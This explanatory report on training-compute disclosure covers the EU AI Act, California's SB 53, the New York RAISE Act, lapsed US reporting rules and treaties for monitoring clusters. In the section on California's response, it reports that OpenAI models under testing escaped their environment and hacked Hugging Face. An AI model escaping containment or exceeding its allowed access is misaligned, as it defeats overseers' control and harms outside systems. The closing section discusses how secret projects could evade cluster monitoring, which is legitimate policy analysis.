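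The losses are of limited use to a rival, which can't run its own models on OpenAI's or Anthropic's private code. A rival probably learns more from the compute limit. A developer that had assumed it needed several times 10²⁶ FLOP to reach the frontier now knows that Anthropic used less, although it still has to work out how.

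## What regulators can see

Governments can learn about a training run from what the developer publishes, from what it reports confidentially to an authority, or from inspections of its records and systems. Under the laws now in force, developers mostly have to publish their safety plans, while their compute figures stay in confidential files. European officials can therefore ask for figures that researchers and other governments don't see.

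### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers the most models. Its Annex XI lists what providers of general-purpose models must document, including the computing resources they used for training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. Providers must give this documentation on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. They don't have to publish it, and officials who receive it must protect trade secrets.

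The list doesn't explicitly include the type and number of chips, their utilization or the interconnect. The AI Office could ask for these as "other relevant details related to the training", but a provider might argue that a FLOP total and a number of days are enough. The AI Office could calculate the cluster's average speed from those two figures, but not the number of chips.

The energy figure could help check the compute figure. Based on Epoch AI's power figures and excluding cooling, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% MFU takes about 100 gigawatt-hours on H100s and about 58 on GB200s. An official who knew the chip type could compare the reported compute with the electricity bill. However, if a provider doesn't know its energy use, Annex XI lets it estimate the figure from the computing resources used, and that estimate can't reveal an error in the compute figure.

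Companies that build products on another company's model receive separate documents. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, these documents must give the companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The EU AI Act's *Annex XII* lists the required contents, which do not include training compute. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to produce either set of documents unless the model poses systemic risk.

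The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider then has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting serious incidents, though it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list needn't give their compute. A model's presence on the list doesn't prove that it passed 10²⁵ FLOP, because the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

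The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept both the hardware method and the architecture method, within a tolerance of 30%. A provider can use either method before training starts, based on the planned cluster or the planned model size and token count. Near the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the tolerance can determine whether an estimate falls above or below it, since a provider could honestly estimate 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a run that took 1.1 × 10²⁵.

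The choice of what to count can matter more than the choice of method. The Act's preamble includes activities intended to improve a model before release, such as synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. That seems to cover the GPUs that produce attempts during reinforcement learning (RL), which can far outnumber those updating the model.

Providers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter includes a form for the facts in Annex XI that marks which entries are for authorities and which are for companies building on the model. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, mentions the chapter when explaining how providers document energy use.

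Signing the Code doesn't seem to make companies publicly disclose more about compute. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies in the 2025 Transparency Index, but mostly because they disclosed more about topics like usage policies.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, although providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can demand documents and evaluate a model directly, including through its source code. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a model's risks or withdraw the model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

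These inspection powers apply to the model. The evaluation provisions include nothing about visiting a data center or examining a cluster's logs, so officials who doubted a reported figure would probably have to demand the underlying records.

### The US reporting rules that lapsed

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required reports on clusters as well as models. Companies developing or planning to develop a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training, their security measures and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The order didn't require companies to publish any of this.

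A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data center, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and could together, in theory, perform 10²⁰ operations per second. The order didn't specify a number format. An H100's peak speed varies by a factor of four depending on the format and on whether the sparsity feature counts, so the threshold could have meant anywhere from about 25,000 to 101,000 H100s. Meta's cluster of 24,576 H100s would have fallen just short even at the highest peak speed.

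Together, the two duties could have let officials check what they were told. Many developers rent their chips, so the government would have heard from both the cluster's owner and the company training on it. A developer that understated its compute would have had to explain why it needed such a large cluster.

The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

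### California, New York and Illinois

California considered putting duties on cluster operators too. The April 2024 text of California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have required operators to have procedures for assessing customers who used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed the bill. SB 53, the narrower law he signed in September 2025, leaves out this requirement and relies on what developers report about themselves.

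SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to National Law Review, the most demanding duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million including affiliates. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the threshold counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, RL or other major changes. Each release built on the same pretrained model would therefore include that model's compute in its total. This list doesn't mention synthetic data, unlike the preamble to the EU's AI Act, so the same model could have different totals in California and Europe.

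The law splits information between the public and the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. It covers basics such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use.
- Large frontier developers must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and add summaries of their risk assessments to each transparency report.
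- Large frontier developers must send the Office summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months.
- All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

None of these requires a figure for compute, chips or training time. According to the California Assembly's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The bill also exempts incident reports and the summaries of internal risks from public-records requests. The public can sometimes infer a minimum for compute, because a company that says it is reporting as a frontier developer has presumably started at least one run intended to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, but they can't tell from this which model the run was for.

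New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The act doesn't require developers to publish training compute either. Illinois has since enacted its own law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

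Other states have considered measures based on spending. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and would apply to anyone who spent $100 million or more over the previous year and put at least $5 million into one model. A spending test is easier to audit from invoices, but as with DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure, the total depends on which costs are counted. A developer that counts only the final run at a rental price will report far less than one that includes experiments and staff.

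| Rule | Who reports | What they report about training | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Providers of general-purpose models, with an exemption for many open ones | Compute, training time, energy | Authorities, on request |
| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ FLOP | Providers of models above the threshold | That the model has crossed it or will | The Commission, which lists models with systemic risk |
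| US executive order, 2023 to January 2025 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Training activities, security and safety tests | Commerce Department |
| US executive order, 2023 to January 2025 | Owners of large clusters | Location and total computing power | Commerce Department |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | No compute figure | The public and the Office of Emergency Services |
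| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | No compute figure | The public and the state |

### The July 2026 hack and California's response

The first serious test of California's SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The state said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily, and in August it asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

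McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who announced the limit on Claude's training compute, attributes the gap to the law's reliance on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's request suggests another cause, since it concerns when the law applies and which incidents count. SB 53 defines critical incidents narrowly, and several of its categories require death or injury. If this definition is why the law didn't apply, lowering the compute threshold wouldn't have helped. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of the models involved, so outsiders can't tell whether they were below 10²⁶ FLOP.

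In November, the state published recommendations for much stronger rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists mandatory baseline standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Independent testing during training would be a form of inspection, which SB 53 lacks. The announcement doesn't propose publishing compute figures. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported on December 2 that Newsom planned an executive order to help agencies put new AI rules into effect faster.

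### Federal proposals in December 2026

Congress hasn't replaced the reporting duties that Trump revoked. A bill drafted by Anthropic began circulating in Congress in October 2026. It treats models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The Next Web reported that the draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording.

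David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He raised the issue again on November 30, after Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use about 100 times as much compute as the 10²⁵-FLOPs threshold, and that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

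His comparison assumes that leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOP to train. That may be right for some of them, and the higher estimates for GPT-6 Astra are close to that figure. Four days later, McCandlish said that most of the year's Claude models had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Sacks has a stronger case on cost. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% MFU, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. A revenue test like California's would address much of this objection, because a startup could cross the compute threshold without taking on the heaviest duties.

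### What public figures would add

Published training figures let outsiders check whether a law applies to a model. SB 53 had been in force for eleven months before anyone outside Anthropic could be confident that most of the year's Claude models were below its threshold, and outsiders still can't tell which ones. Anyone can calculate that Llama 3 405B exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP and that EngGPT2 is far below it.

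California law requires the state's Department of Technology to consider each year whether to recommend changes to the definitions of frontier models and developers. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outside parties can verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria, since a developer can calculate the planned compute with one multiplication. It does badly on the third as long as developers keep the inputs secret.

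Legislators also need accurate figures to choose a threshold. A legislator who accepted Nesov's original guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Opus 4 series would have expected a 10²⁶ threshold to cover those models easily.

If developers routinely published chip counts and run lengths, forecasters could tell whether growth came from bigger clusters or longer runs. That would help anyone planning power supplies and governments deciding how quickly they need new rules.

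Public reports help officials enforce export controls mainly with developers that followed the rules. DeepSeek could safely name its H800s, which complied with the US rules of the time, and its figures were detailed enough for outsiders to check that 2,048 of them could have handled the training. A company that had obtained banned chips would leave them out or name others. Officials would then have to rely on sales records, reports from cloud companies and technical evidence such as the traces that chips leave in a model's weights. Requiring developers to state their hardware could still help, because officials could compare the statement with those traces and punish a false one.

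Wan and colleagues don't expect market pressure to improve transparency on the most opaque topics, including training compute, and suggest that governments consider intervening. The Index's results support this expectation, since most of the companies that disclosed little about compute in 2025 had plenty of customers.

### Why confidential reports might be enough

A regulator can use a figure without publishing it. If the AI Office knows that a model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, it can apply the extra duties without telling the provider's competitors. Confidential reporting also lets officials ask for details that no company would publish, such as the layout of a network or the terms of a cloud contract. It is probably a better tool than public disclosure for deciding whether one model is above a threshold.

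The main weakness of reporting to regulators is that few people check the figures. Readers can recalculate the numbers in a public report, and some have errors, such as the published percentages for Llama 3's interruptions. An official who receives a total without its inputs can only accept it or ask for more, and a regulator with few engineers may not know what to ask.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while empowering government bodies to verify what they say. It also argues that California needs to strengthen the organizations that evaluate AI models. The law doesn't yet give officials much to verify about compute, because no report has to state it. One safeguard is that SB 53 protects employees who report serious risks or violations of the law.

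Other governments also cannot see confidential reports, though their own rules may depend on the same facts. A regulator could partly address this by publishing industry totals, such as the number of models trained each year with more than 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. These totals would reveal little about any one company if they covered enough companies, but only a handful train models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a rival might guess which companies' models were counted.

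### Compute as a measure of capability

The more basic objection is that compute matters less than it once did. DeepSeek-V3, which Willison called "frontier-class", took less than a tenth of Llama 3 405B's compute, so the EU's presumption of systemic risk applies to Llama 3 405B but not to DeepSeek-V3.

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning further weaken the link between training compute and capability. A training compute total can include reinforcement learning, but not the extra computation a model does when answering.

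According to the news article *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, California's 2025 expert report on frontier AI opposed relying on compute alone but said it could serve as an "initial filter" for deciding which developers deserve closer attention. The report gave more weight to risk evaluations and assessments of a model's effects. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) similarly acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and need further legislation.

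EU officials can designate a capable model even if its training compute is below the law's threshold, because the threshold only creates a presumption. California's law makes a compute threshold part of its definition of a frontier model, so its rules for frontier models don't cover a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however capable it is.

The alternatives to compute also have problems. A developer can't use a capability test to find out before training whether a law will apply, and could make a model look weaker than it is. Pretraining loss is available earlier, and Kaplan notes that researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but it doesn't measure what RL adds. Compute is still the only one of these measures that a developer can plan in advance and an authority can check against purchases and electricity use. That makes it useful for deciding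 whom to examine, even if it is a poor predictor of the results.

### A threshold of 10²⁶ or 10²⁵

McCandlish wants to keep compute thresholds but lower them. According to 凤凰网, he argued that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone could miss some capable models, because many recent improvements came from better algorithms. He expects this to continue as AI does more of the research, so capabilities could improve faster even if training runs don't grow much. By this reasoning, regulators should also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

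According to McCandlish, Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for models from large developers. He said the change might affect Anthropic more than most companies, because it believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals and more of its models would be regulated. Sacks's objection doesn't depend on that claim, because Anthropic could have more regulated models than any other company and still bear the cost more easily than a smaller company.

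The lower threshold would cover more of the frontier. It would also cover Llama 3 405B, which is more than two years old and far behind the best current models. It would probably still miss Beam, a much newer model whose pretraining took about a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. Any fixed threshold will cover some outdated models and miss some newer ones, and such misses will become more common as methods improve.

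In Patel and Han's experiments with small models, training became nearly twice as efficient each year, which gives a rough idea of how long a lower threshold would last. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ in about three and a half years, or in about two if efficiency tripled each year. A legislature that chose 10²⁵ would need to review it regularly, as SB 53 already requires for its own definitions.

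### Treaties that monitor large clusters

Some proposals for international agreements depend on compute even more heavily. If training a dangerous model takes an enormous cluster, governments can watch the few sites that are large enough. The day after McCandlish's statement, backslashN asked on LessWrong whether this monitoring would still work. The post described Plan A, a proposal for developers to share their algorithmic improvements publicly. This seemed safe because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If a frontier model takes less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, smaller, unmonitored clusters might already be enough, or might be soon.

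At 40% MFU, 10²⁶ FLOP takes 90 days on about 32,500 H100s, or a year on 8,000. By Epoch AI's figures, the smaller cluster would draw about 12 megawatts before cooling, well under 1% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Even the cluster of 32,500 might not have had to be reported under the 2023 executive order. Its peak speed with 16-bit numbers is about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, less than a third of the order's threshold, although the highest peak speed Nvidia advertises would put it over the threshold.

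Another commenter in the thread, 2001zhaozhao, concluded more narrowly that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so the agreement could still pause AI development, but not for as long.

Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. Anthropic's strongest models may have exceeded the limit. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and the methods developed since then are about three times as efficient, matching it today would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP. A more capable model such as Fable 5.2 would take more. Monitoring would then have to cover clusters several times smaller than the one that trained the original model, but not every small data center.

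A secret project would also need compute for experiments, which the limit on Claude's training doesn't appear to include. If the final run used a quarter of the total, as disclosures or outside estimates suggest it did in some projects, the whole effort would take 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 32,000 H100s for a year, which would be harder to hide than the 8,000 needed for the final run alone. But much of the experimental work goes into finding better methods, and under Plan A a secret project could read about those methods instead. Publishing them therefore makes monitoring harder by reducing both the size of the final run and the number of experiments needed to prepare for it.

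If efficiency doubled each year, a yearlong run that needs 8,000 H100s now would need 1,000 in three years. An agreement that set a threshold for cluster size would have to keep lowering it, and each reduction would give inspectors many more sites to visit. Tracking chips from the factory onward would work better for small clusters, but it would miss chips sold before the agreement began.
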